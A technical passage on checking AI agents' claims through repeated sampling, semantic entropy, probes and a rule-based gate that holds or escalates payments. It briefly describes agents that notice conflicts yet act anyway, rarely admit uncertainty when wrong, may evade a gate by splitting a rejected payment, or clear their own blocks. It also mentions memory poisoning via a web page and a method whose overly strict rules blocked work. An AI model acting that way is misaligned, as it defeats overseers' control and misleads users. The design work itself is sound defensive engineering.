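The entry should also store the original passages, the method that found the conflict and the version of any model involved, so that a person can review the verdict and the software can rerun the check after an update. When a check finds no conflict, the software should record which claims it compared and leave their states unchanged. An unknown claim shouldn't be marked as supported just because a judge that misses a third of planted contradictions didn't find one.

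## Detecting inconsistency by asking the model again

An agent often makes a claim only once. If its notes give 3 April as an invoice's due date and nothing else in the run mentions a due date, a check that compares existing statements can't test that date. The software can instead ask the model for the date several more times and see whether the answers agree. This assumes that a model will usually repeat an answer it has good grounds for, and will otherwise give a different one each time.

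### Semantic entropy

Language models choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Some of these answers differ only in wording, such as "3 April" and "It's due on 3 April". *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure that counts only differences in meaning. It is meant to detect what the paper calls confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on something irrelevant such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one.

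The method has three steps:

1. Sample *K* answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. The question matters because "3 April" alone isn't a statement and entails nothing.
3. Compute *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of each group and the sum runs over all the groups.

In the full version, *p* comes from the probabilities the model assigned to the answers in the group. A simpler version counts the answers instead, so it works even if the model's provider doesn't reveal probabilities, and it performed about as well.

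Suppose the software asks five times when the invoice is due. Three answers mean 3 April, one means 18 April and one means 2 May, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the first group contributes about 0.31 and the others about 0.32 each, which gives *H* ≈ 0.95 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). Five answers can split in only seven ways:

| Sizes of the groups | *H* in nats |
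|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.50 |
| 3, 2 | 0.67 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.05 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 |

Setting a threshold on *H* therefore means choosing which of these splits to accept. Small samples are also noisy. If a model answers 3 April 80% of the time and 18 April otherwise, five answers will all match in about a third of checks, and ten answers will all match in about 11%. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes adding samples only until the entropy estimate is good enough, which saves money on questions where a few answers are sufficient.

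The sampling temperature also affects the result. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which is fairly random, and generated the answer they were judging in a separate run at 0.1. Pesaranghader and Li warn that too much randomness inflates the entropy, while too little can hide real instability.

A longer text needs an extra step because two versions may differ only in which facts they cover. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method, checks whether newly sampled texts support or contradict the original.

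### Changing the question

Repeating the same prompt can't reveal that an answer depends on the prompt's wording. In an example from Pesaranghader and Li, a model gives a company's profit as $3.7 billion when asked "What was the company's Q2 2024 profit?" and as $4.1 billion when asked how much profit it reported for the second quarter. Each wording might produce the same figure every time, so only comparing answers across wordings would reveal the inconsistency. The rephrased question has to keep the original meaning. "When is the invoice due?" and "When should we pay the invoice?" can have different correct answers if the supplier offers a discount for early payment.

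Another method is to ask a question and its negation. If a model answers yes to both "Is order 17 open?" and "Is it false that order 17 is open?", at least one answer is wrong. The second question has to be an exact negation, because a model could correctly answer no to both "Is order 17 open?" and "Is order 17 cancelled?" if the order is complete. Some models may also tend to answer yes or handle negated sentences badly, in which case the conflict would reveal little about the order.

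Asking related questions can test an answer more rigorously than repeating the same one. The software might ask for the invoice's net amount, tax and total in three separate conversations, then use ordinary code to check that the first two add up to the third. If the model consistently misreads the total as 5,172 euros instead of 5,712, repeating the question won't reveal the error, but the addition check will. The conversations should be separate because a model that can see its earlier answers may adjust later ones to fit. Lin and Tao's group used the same principle with birth-date comparisons, which can't all be right if they form a loop.

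These checks need a constraint that the answers must satisfy. Amounts, dates and quantities usually have one, but the answer to "Did the supplier agree to the new terms?" may not. The answers can also satisfy the constraint and all be wrong. For example, if the model has opened the invoice for order 71 by mistake, the net amount, tax and total on that invoice will still add up.

### How well disagreement predicts errors

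Researchers usually score such methods by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. In the original study, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and question sets. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning averaged 0.69, and asking the model whether its answer was true averaged 0.70. The researchers used ten samples per question. They withheld the background passages because the models made too few errors when they could read them. An agent usually has documents to read, so its errors may be of a different kind.

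A newer comparison was less favourable. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, tested 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, with five samples per question and four open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range across the models for ordinary questions and for a set of single tool calls:

| Method | What it needs | Questions | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Several answers | 0.59–0.66 | 0.60–0.63 (two models) |
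| SelfCheckGPT, with an inference classifier | Several answers | 0.63–0.74 | 0.60–0.68 |
| The model's stated confidence | One answer | 0.62–0.68 | 0.50–0.69 |
| Perplexity (average token probability) | Token probabilities | 0.67–0.76 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Semantic entropy probe | Activations | 0.65–0.81 | 0.66–0.88 |
| SAPLMA, a probe for correctness | Activations and labelled answers | 0.74–0.81 | 0.86–0.93 |

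Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities of the answer the model has already given, yet it did better than semantic entropy on questions for all four models. Generating five extra answers for every question is therefore hard to justify.

Semantic entropy did better in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026), scoring 0.75 to 0.88 on trivia questions with four small models. Li and colleagues included multiple-choice questions and questions about supplied texts, and used half as many samples as the original study, which may explain part of the difference. Scores vary so much between set-ups that a company should measure a method on its own tasks before relying on it. Both studies used small models, so neither shows how well the method works on the models behind current commercial agents.

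The comparison also included CCS, which searches a model's internal state for a pattern that gives opposite values to a statement and its negation. CCS scored only 0.54 to 0.62 on questions, but this is weak evidence about asking the model the two questions outright, because that is a different procedure.

### Estimates from the model's activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes them as input. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains one to predict whether semantic entropy would be high, so that the software doesn't have to sample several answers each time. The probe can make this prediction from the question alone, before the model has written anything. Training it still requires sampling several answers to each of many questions, but nobody has to label the answers as right or wrong.

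In Li and colleagues' tests, the probe usually detected errors better than the entropy it was trained to predict. One likely reason is that training on many questions averages out the noise in entropy estimates made from five samples.

Other probes learn directly from labelled right and wrong answers. They outperform entropy probes on familiar tasks but can lose accuracy on new ones. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, such a classifier performed worse when trained on questions from a different dataset. SAPLMA scored highly on tool calls after training on other examples from the same set, so a company would probably need labelled calls from its own systems to get similar results.

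Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, try to reduce this dependence by using a larger model as a reference. Their method learns to predict, from a small model's activations, how likely each of its tokens is to match what the larger model would write. Its scores complemented ordinary confidence measures in medicine and programming, with mixed results in mathematics. Once trained, the method needs only one answer from the small model, whereas sampling or rephrasing takes more computation with every extra answer.

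All of these probes need access to activations, which companies that use a closed model through its provider normally don't have.

### Consistent errors

The biggest problem with using disagreement as a warning is that a model can make the same mistake every time. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't help when a model has learned a common misconception or makes a systematic error in reasoning.

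*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured errors that models repeat when asked again. It counts a wrong answer as consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning. The study tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so consistent errors made up a larger share of the total. If that trend continues in today's much stronger models, asking again will catch a smaller share of their mistakes.

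They then tested how well several methods distinguish right answers from each kind of error. The ranges cover four models and two question sets:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

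Semantic entropy often did worse than guessing on consistent errors. By definition, these errors show no disagreement, while some right answers do, so the wrong answers look more certain than the right ones.

The same weakness limits how safe a system can become by refusing to answer uncertain questions. Suppose 20% of the answers with zero entropy are wrong. Even the strictest threshold accepts those answers, so the error rate can't fall below 20% unless the system stops answering altogether. Phillips and colleagues found such a floor with an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model on biomedical questions. When they set the threshold for a low error rate, the actual rate stayed well above the target. Adding a probe trained to predict whether answers are correct lowered the floor and generally improved results across their tests, although it didn't reliably help on the hardest set of medical questions.

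Token probabilities can add information when the answers all agree. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines them across the samples already drawn for semantic entropy. But a model can assign high probability to every token of a wrong answer, and according to the paper, such errors remain hard to identify.

A second model seems more promising, because models often make different consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. In the last row of the table, the second model only reads the first model's answer, and a probe on the second model's activations predicts whether that answer is right. In one test with Llama-3.1-70B as the reader, this probe alone scored 0.87 on consistent errors by a small Qwen model, compared with 0.83 for a probe on the Qwen model itself. A company that uses a closed model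 could therefore have an open model read its answers and train a probe on the open model, provided it has enough labelled answers.

A simpler arrangement is to ask both models and compare their answers. This would catch many errors that repeatedly asking one model can't, but it would also flag a correct answer whenever only the second model is wrong.

### Shared context

Repeated answers aren't independent evidence if they all rely on the same document. Suppose the forged email is the only item in the agent's context that gives the supplier's bank account. The model will probably repeat the fraudster's number all five times, giving an entropy of zero. Asking a second model wouldn't help, because it would read the same email.

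An agent's earlier decisions can have the same effect. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) repeated two diagnosis queries 500 times each. In the agent version, GPT-5.5 returned exactly the same diagnosis every time for each query. But the researchers had fixed the clarifying questions and the leading hypothesis in advance, so each repetition regenerated only the final wording. Across five models, the entropy over clinical categories never exceeded 0.094 bits. The researchers note that low entropy doesn't show a diagnosis is correct, and here it may show only that the models kept to the hypothesis they were given.

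To test an earlier decision, the software has to restart from a point before that decision. It can also remove one document at a time and repeat the question. If the model can no longer give the account number without the email, the email is the only source for the number and should be recorded as its sole justification. This shows which document needs checking, though it doesn't reveal the forgery.

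### Harmless disagreement

Answers can also differ when none of them is wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and another gave just 1998. The software groups answers together only if each entails the other. The year alone doesn't entail the full date, so the software put these answers in different groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation.

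Many questions an agent faces have several acceptable answers. Before paying the invoice, an agent could read either the ledger or the delivery note first. Five samples of its next step might split three to two, giving an entropy of 0.67, although both choices are fine. Drafts of an email to the supplier will differ even more. The software should therefore ask about the facts that an action depends on, such as the amount and the due date, rather than about the best next step.

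Disagreement may also reflect a real conflict in the evidence. If the model answers that order 17 is open in three samples and cancelled in two, it may have weighed the ledger and the email differently each time. The prompt should instruct the model to cite the passage behind each answer. If the answers cite different documents, the software can record both and mark the claim as contradictory. If they cite the same passage but interpret it differently, or cite nothing, the disagreement shows only that the model is unreliable on this question.

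### An entropy check in a diagnosis system

Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) built semantic entropy into a medical agent system in *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination*. A "nurse" agent first interviews the patient. Software blocks a diagnosis until the nurse has asked about eight standard features of the symptoms, such as onset, location and severity, or has used its 15 turns.

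Five copies of a diagnosing agent then each list possible diagnoses at temperature 0.7. A small inference model groups diagnoses that mean the same thing, and the software computes the entropy of the groups. Another copy, at temperature 0, writes the report. If the entropy is above 0.5, the software adds a warning with the score and the candidate diagnoses before a supervisor agent reviews the report.

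A high score doesn't block a diagnosis by itself, although the paper describes this check as a gate that intercepts divergent diagnoses. The supervisor is told to treat the score as background and to reject a report only for clinical safety reasons. A rejected report goes back for revision, and the system returns no diagnosis if the supervisor rejects three attempts.

A more serious problem is that the formula divides the entropy by its highest possible value for the number of groups, so that scores run from 0 to 1. If each sample gave a single diagnosis, a split of four to one would score 0.72, so any disagreement would exceed the threshold. A split of three to two would score 0.97, higher than the 0.86 for a split of three, one and one, even though the second split has more distinct answers.

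Each sample is actually a list of diagnoses, and the software pools all the lists. If all five agents list the same three diagnoses, each diagnosis makes up a third of the pool, so the score is the maximum, 1, even though the agents agree perfectly. This probably helps explain why the average score in the main test was 0.93. Since no score can exceed 1, an average that high means at least 85% of the cases scored above 0.5. A warning that appears in nearly every case is of little use to the supervisor. Entropy computed over only each agent's first choice would measure disagreement better.

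The researchers tested three versions on 150 exam cases, with Llama-3.1-70B playing the agents and the patients:

| Version | Features collected, out of 8 | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No intake check, one sample | 2.4 | 38.0% |
| Intake check, one sample | 6.4 | 32.7% |
| Intake check, five samples | 6.7 | 49.3% |

The last version looks much better, but a case counted as correct if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in the pooled lists, and five samples had more chances to include it than one. The researchers also left the supervisor out of the test, so the results don't show whether the warnings stopped any wrong diagnoses. More complete interviews tended to have lower entropy, but the correlation of −0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation.

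The intake check has clearer support. Checking a list of required inputs nearly tripled the number of features the nurse asked about. That didn't improve the diagnoses on its own, but it prevented the system from proceeding on a nearly empty history.

### Asking again during an agent's run

Most of these methods judge a single answer, but an agent's user cares about the whole run. As *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) explains, some methods score a run by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, and others use the least certain step. Multiplying assumes that errors at different steps are independent, while using the least certain step assumes that they occur together.

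Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that errors in real runs of up to 50 steps are connected. The agents' stated confidence was not consistently better than a simple baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run. A check early in a run therefore shouldn't count as clearance for a payment 40 steps later.

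Sampling at every step would take a lot of computation. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) notes that methods based on several samples need at least five passes through the model. Five extra samples at each of 50 steps would mean 250 extra generations. Grouping the five answers could add up to 20 more model calls per step, because it takes up to ten comparisons, each made in both directions.

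Much of an agent's computation goes into rereading its long context, and caching can avoid most of this. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) measured how much extra computation several signals required on AppWorld, a set of agent tasks. Asking the model to judge a proposed action took about 7,600 extra tokens with a Gemma model and 8,900 with a Qwen model, roughly as many as the agent's own step. Caching the context reduced the extra reading to between 33 and 75 tokens. Token probabilities required no extra computation because the model produces them anyway. Caching would help repeated sampling too, although the model would still have to write each new answer in full.

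One way to save money is to use a cheap signal at every step and a more expensive check only when the signal indicates trouble. *ReDAct* (2026) does something similar with two models. A small model proposes each action, and a larger one takes over if the uncertainty score exceeds a threshold. A confident mistake by the small model won't trigger the handover, so the software should also check every action that is costly or hard to undo, however certain the model appears.

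For the invoice, it makes sense to sample several answers about the amount, the due date and whether the supplier's email cancels the order, because the model has to interpret text and the payment depends on the result. Sampling adds nothing when code can read the value from the ledger. It is also a poor way to find out whether someone verified the bank account. If no file contains the answer, the five samples are guesses and can't replace running the check.

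The result of asking again shouldn't change a claim's state on its own, because five matching answers don't count as evidence in the record. The record should still store the question, the answers and the context they came from, so that later readers can see what the answers agreed or disagreed about.

Repeating a step to check for consistency is risky when the step has side effects. Running the payment step five times could pay the supplier five times. The software can instead ask the model for five proposed payment calls, without executing them, and compare the amounts and account numbers with ordinary code. If they match and the other checks pass, it executes one. This tests only the model's choice of action. To see how the bank's system would respond, the software would have to run the step in a test copy of that system.

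Even lookups may not be safe to repeat. A one-time code works only once, and a ledger can change between readings, so the answers may differ for good reasons. All samples should therefore receive the same saved tool results, although they will then share any error in those results. If a payment request times out, the agent should check whether the money has left the account before trying again.

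## Turning recorded states into a decision

Once the record marks the status of order 17 as contradictory and the bank check as unknown, it is safer to decide what happens to the payment with fixed rules in the gate than to leave the decision to the model. Showing the model these states and using its output to decide is simpler, but models often detect a conflict and then proceed as if there were none.

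### Noticing a conflict without acting on it

*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) traces the problem to Nelson and Narens's distinction between monitoring one's own thinking and controlling it. A model that monitors well can detect conflicts in its evidence, but the user gains little unless detecting them changes which action the model chooses.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, tested this with four-turn conversations on topics including health, finance and technical safety. The user asked a general question, then a more specific one, then asked the model to reconcile the evidence, and finally asked what to do. At each turn, software retrieved five documents from a collection in which the researchers had planted misleading evidence, and added them to those the model already had.

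| Model | Acknowledged the conflict (third turn) | Dangerous recommendation (fourth turn) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44% | 55% |
| Llama-3-8B | 24% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 18% |

The model that acknowledged conflicts most often also gave the most dangerous recommendations, but both measures are unreliable. Software counted an acknowledgement whenever it found certain keywords, and "however" alone accounted for 41% to 68% of the acknowledgements. A small language model judged whether recommendations were dangerous, and its agreement with human raters was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The human raters considered only 15% of Qwen2.5-7B's recommendations dangerous, and 6% of Mistral-7B's.

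The finding from the human ratings is more solid. For each of the four models, dangerous recommendations were about as common after an acknowledgement as without one, differing by at most 2.2 percentage points. The raters labelled only 450 pairs of responses across all the tests, so they could have missed a moderate effect. The models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024.

Newer models do better, but the gap remains. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, documents that contradicted facts the models knew. In multiple-choice tests, about a third of the answers mentioned the conflict. Unlike in Yu and colleagues' tests, models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer. This link may exist partly because implausible documents are easier both to spot and to resist. Gemini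 and Qwen models sometimes pointed out the conflict but still adopted the document's wrong answer. Gemini and the two open models also often noted a conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer.

Models report conflicts more readily when asked about them. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), models given two incompatible persona instructions acknowledged the conflict in 72% of responses when asked about it directly, but in only 22% of ordinary responses. This suggests using models to detect conflicts and the gate to make the decision.

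In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) measured how often whole agents admitted any uncertainty when their final answers were wrong. On one set of research questions, OpenHands with GPT-5 did so in 1.6% of these cases and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 in 13.9%. A short instruction to name unresolved conflicts raised both figures to about 61%, but GPT-5's accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. Sun and colleagues recommend building an explicit option to abstain or escalate into the software around the model, so that a later tool call can't overwrite a conflict the agent has raised.

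The format of an action makes this worse. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents using GPT-OSS and Llama models. The agents responded to conflicting sources with a tool call in 887 runs, and 876 of those calls came with no text. A payment call has fields for the amount and the account, but usually none for doubts. A gate can therefore add a qualification to a message, but it must either allow or block an action.

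### The decision table

The gate has six possible outcomes. It can *release* a response or action, release a response *with a qualification*, send the proposal back to the model to *revise*, have the agent *seek evidence*, *escalate* to a person, or *withhold* the proposal. The agent holds off on an action while it revises it, looks for evidence or consults a person.

| What the record shows | If a response states the claim | If an action needs the claim |
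|---|---|---|
| Supported | Release | Release |
| Supported, but out of date | Release with the date of the evidence | Seek evidence |
| Unknown | Release with a qualification | Seek evidence, then escalate |
| Contradictory | Release with both sides stated | Seek evidence, then escalate |
| The opposite claim is supported | Revise | Revise |
| The step is blocked | Release a message naming what is missing | Escalate to someone who can supply it |

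The gate withholds the action if the person refuses or doesn't reply in time.

The rules for responses are looser because a reader can take a stated doubt into account. But some messages have the same effect as actions. If the agent emails the supplier to promise payment on Friday, the supplier may rely on that promise, so the gate should apply the rules in the last column.

A proposal usually involves several claims in different states, so the gate also needs an order of precedence:

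```
decide(proposal):
    if proposal is a permitted lookup:
        return RELEASE

    claims  = claims it states + claims its rules require
    refuted = claims whose opposite is supported
    open    = claims that are contradictory, unknown,
              out of date or unchecked
    missing = inputs, permissions or checks that block the step

    if refuted:
        if revisions_used < 2: return REVISE(refuted)
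        return ESCALATE(refuted)

    if proposal is a response:
        if open: return RELEASE_WITH_QUALIFICATION(open)
        return RELEASE

    checks = checks on open claims that the agent can run
             and has not yet run
    if checks: return SEEK_EVIDENCE(checks)
    if open or missing: return ESCALATE(open + missing)
    return RELEASE

# ESCALATE ends in WITHHOLD if the reviewer refuses
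# or does not answer in time.
```

Refuted claims come first because a revised proposal may depend on different claims. If the invoice shows the wrong amount, there is no point checking the bank account yet. The agent seeks evidence before the gate escalates so that a person receives one complete question instead of several partial ones. This also avoids asking a manager to approve a payment that a phone call might rule out. If approvals take days, though, it may be better to request approval while the other checks run.

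When a rule has alternatives, each alternative needs its own list of claims. If company policy allows payment when the order is open or a manager has approved an exception, the gate should run this procedure on each list and release the payment only if every claim on at least one list is supported. This prevents the gate from releasing a payment when the order's status is disputed and the approval is missing, a combination that the four-valued "or" could treat as permission.

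### The invoice again

Of the four claims that the payment for order 17 needs, only the order's status and the bank check are still open, and none is refuted. The gate therefore holds the payment and tells the agent to do two things: ask the supplier about the cancellation, using a phone number already on file, and run the bank check. What happens next depends on the results:

| Result | Outcome |
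|---|---|
| The supplier explains that the email was about another order, and the bank check succeeds | Release |
| The supplier confirms the cancellation, and a clerk corrects the ledger | Revise |
| The supplier doesn't answer, and the bank check succeeds | Escalate, with the ledger entry and the email attached |
| The supplier withdraws the email, but the verification service is down | Escalate, naming the missing bank check |

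After a confirmed cancellation, the agent can't propose the same payment in different words. It might propose returning the goods, or ask the accounts department whether the company owes something for keeping them.

In the meantime, the agent can tell its user: "The payment is on hold. The ledger lists order 17 as open, but an email from the supplier describes it as cancelled. I found no record of a bank check." Each sentence is supported because it describes the evidence or the payment's status and doesn't state whether the order is actually open. A good qualification often replaces a disputed claim with supported claims about the sources.

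### Conflicts that more evidence can't settle

Using a fixed table means assuming that evidence could eventually show which claim is right. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 541 cases about an agent's memory of its user in which this assumption fails. In one, the user prefers to be contacted in different ways at different times, and the question doesn't specify which situation applies. Both memories are accurate, so deleting either would be a mistake.

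Simple rules did badly on such cases. Taking the majority view produced a tie in 28.0% of the cases about context, and a detector that looked for opposing words found only 18.1% of the conflicts. Even with complete memories, all five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were better at recognising a conflict than at asking the question that would resolve it.

Yang and colleagues therefore have the model choose one of six actions before it writes: commit, give a conditional answer, ask the user, verify, defer, or suggest a reversible trial. Most of these have a counterpart in the decision table, where asking the user and verifying are both ways of seeking evidence. The table doesn't include a reversible trial, which suits advice about a sleep schedule better than it suits a bank transfer, though a company could schedule a payment and leave itself a day to cancel. Choosing an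 action first made the answers' confidence match the evidence better in all three models tested, but Gemini's answers also left out more of what the user needed.

This method returns the decision to the model, which is acceptable for everyday advice. For a payment, the gate can restrict the model to outcomes at least as cautious as the one in the table. The model could then ask the user about a claim recorded as supported, but it couldn't commit to one recorded as contradictory.

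### A gate for an agent's statements

*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a gate for what an agent says about itself, its user and the people or organisations they deal with. It targets statements such as "you asked me to share this document", which an agent might make because a malicious web page put the idea into its memory.

The gate works as follows:

1. The model drafts a reply, using only records that the recipient may see.
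2. Software splits the draft into statements and turns each into a structured query.
3. A second component, the resolver, looks up each query and returns a status, any warning flags, the evidence that the reply may use, and a protected note of the reasons.
4. The gate passes, qualifies or removes each statement, or asks the model for a revision. Every revision goes back to step 2.

The status is *supported*, *unknown* or *unavailable*. It is unavailable if, for example, someone has erased or sealed a necessary record. The flags are *conflicted*, *stale* and *withheld*. If two incompatible claims each have enough evidence, the result is *supported* with a *conflicted* flag. A rule can be written to ignore flags, so He and Yu also require the statement to include the right qualification.

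The withheld flag covers records that exist but that the recipient isn't allowed to see. Even a refusal such as "I can't show you her medical file" confirms that the file exists, so the gate can give the same reply whether a record is missing, sealed or confidential. For the same reason, the model never receives the resolver's protected note. The advice to tell users exactly what is missing applies only to users who are allowed to know it.

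He and Yu tested the gate on 24 cases they wrote by hand. In 19 cases, releasing the statement without a qualification would have been unsafe, and in the other five the statement was properly supported. The gate blocked 17 of the 19 unsafe statements, replaced the other two with a message about the conflict, and passed all five supported statements. A rule that checked only a label for each record's source released 18 of the 19. Such a label doesn't show that several records come from one conversation, that a permission has expired, or that the user has since changed their mind.

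This result shows only that the program follows its rules on these cases, which reached it as structured claims. No language model drafted a reply, and no software had to find the claims in one. He and Yu also prove that every covered statement the gate releases meets its rules, but the proof assumes that the software extracts every claim correctly and that no message can bypass the gate. The extraction assumption is hard to meet. In "As you approved last week, I have sent the file", the claim about approval sits in a subordinate clause, and if the software misses it, the claim goes unchecked.

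### Whether missing evidence should stop an action

A strict gate stops an action whenever a claim it needs is unknown, while a lenient one stops it only if there is evidence against the claim. *OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in an agent that repairs faults in a simulated factory. A language model reads old maintenance records and proposes rules, explanations and actions, and a program with fixed logic checks them against current readings. The program blocks an action if a condition is violated, but not just because a reading is missing. Repairs, unlike inspections, also need a confirmed explanation of the fault.

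Suppose an old record describes a machine that stopped because the storage unit feeding it was empty and no new material was arriving. Workers refilled the unit and the machine restarted. Now a different machine has stopped, and the model suspects the same cause. The program compares the two conditions with current readings:

| Stock in the unit | Incoming material | Explanation | Can it justify a refill? |
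|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not yet read | Open | No |
| 0 | None | Confirmed | Yes |
| 0 | Arriving | Refuted | No |
| 5 | Not yet read | Refuted | No |

In the first row, the agent can inspect the supply line and try again. When an explanation is confirmed, the agent may make only the repair specified for it, and only on a unit named in that explanation. The program also rechecks the readings just before the repair, so an earlier confirmation isn't enough if any of those readings is now unknown. If the repair goes ahead and the fault remains, the explanation counts as refuted. But if the factory's software rejects the command, the agent has learned nothing about the cause.

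The researchers tested OntoAct with GPT-5.6 Luna and compared it with six other methods. The table includes the strongest of them, IfR, which uses rules in ordinary language:

| Factory size | Repaired, OntoAct | Repaired, IfR | Wrong repairs per task, OntoAct | Wrong repairs per task, IfR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 78.6% | 64.3% | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| Medium | 83.3% | 66.7% | 2.4 | 11.9 |
| Large | 90.0% | 65.0% | 1.6 | 17.8 |

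These gains come from the whole system, including the way it learns from the records, so we can't tell how much the blocking rules contributed. The rules also allowed some wrong repairs, because an explanation can fit every reading it mentions and still be false. In the simulation, a wrong repair only wastes time.

NeSyC, another method in the comparison, shows the danger of being too strict. In the factory tests, it made no wrong repairs, but no successful ones either. In a separate survival game, it learned overly restrictive conditions, which blocked its plans and left it waiting repeatedly.

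A payment gate can use the same division. "Someone verified the bank account" should be on a list of claims that need support, because paying a stranger is costly and hard to reverse. "Nobody has reported the goods as damaged" belongs on a second list, of conditions that stop the payment only if there is evidence against them. Most deliveries produce no report either way, so requiring proof that the goods are undamaged would hold up nearly every payment. If a company knows how likely a condition is to fail, it can replace this yes-or-no choice with a numerical threshold.

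### How much to stop

The gate can stop a single claim, an action or the whole run. It should normally stop as little as it can, using the recorded justifications to find what depends on the doubtful information. If the status of order 17 is in dispute, the agent has to hold the payment for that order but can still pay for order 18. If the supplier's bank account is in doubt, the agent has to hold every payment to that account, including those for undisputed orders.

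When the software removes a claim from a response, it should also remove everything that depends on that claim, or have the model rewrite the passage. For example, if the agent writes "The supplier cancelled the order, so we should return the goods", deleting only the first half leaves a recommendation with no stated reason.

Stopping the whole run makes sense when the record may be unreliable, for example if someone has tampered with it or the agent has been reading the wrong company's files. It is also the right response if the agent tries to get around the gate, such as by splitting a rejected payment into smaller ones. Even then, the software may need to finish or undo a step already in progress, since stopping halfway through a transfer between two ledgers could leave them inconsistent.

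### When a check fails

Detectors crash, time out and return text that other software can't read. The most dangerous bug is a failed check that returns an empty list of conflicts, because the gate then treats the claims as if the detector had found nothing wrong with them. Each check should therefore return one of three results: conflict found, no conflict found, or did not run. The pseudocode counts the last as "unchecked", so an action waits even if its claims are otherwise supported.

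An outage can therefore stop all payments, and someone could cause one deliberately by sending a document too long for the detector to process. A company can limit the damage by having staff do the checks by hand during an outage, using the same list of required claims. Permitted lookups can continue, and so can responses if they include a note that the usual checks did not run. Letting payments through unchecked would be worse than stopping them, because anyone who could crash the detector could then bypass it.

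A similar problem arises when the agent runs out of attempts. OntoAct limits the number of proposals per turn. When the agent reaches the limit, its last proposal goes to the component that executes commands, together with the program's verdict. Whether a rejected action runs then depends on how that component treats the verdict. In a payment system, the component should be unable to execute a rejected action.

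The record can also change between the check and the action. He and Yu's gate saves which version of the record the model used for its draft and compares it with the current version at release. If they differ, the gate checks the draft again, unless company policy allows a dated statement such as "as of the last session". A payment should always get the second check, because the supplier's cancellation could arrive in the few seconds between the first check and the payment.

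### Who may clear a state

Only new evidence should change a claim's state. The model can propose evidence, but it shouldn't be able to mark a conflict as resolved, since it could then remove whatever was blocking its own action. He and Yu apply a similar rule to where claims come from. A claim that comes only from the model can enter their record as a hypothesis, but no later step can turn it into an observed event or a report from the user.

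The evidence also has to be independent of the source in question, so a second email from the same address can't clear up doubts about the first. He and Yu apply the same test as the one based on De Kleer's labels, treating two claims as independent only if they share no original source.

Sometimes a manager approves a payment even though the records still conflict on whether the order is open, perhaps because the supplier is threatening to stop deliveries. The approval permits the payment but doesn't resolve the conflict. If the software marked the claim that the order is open as "supported", the agent might later rely on it to accept another delivery. The software should instead store the approval as a separate claim that names the manager, the payment, the amount and an expiry date, and leave the original claim marked as contradictory.

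Who is allowed to clear a state can depend on the claim. A warehouse worker can confirm that the goods arrived but probably shouldn't approve a change of bank account. Many companies would also want a second person involved in the account change, so that one employee can't both enter a number and confirm it.

### How many revisions to allow

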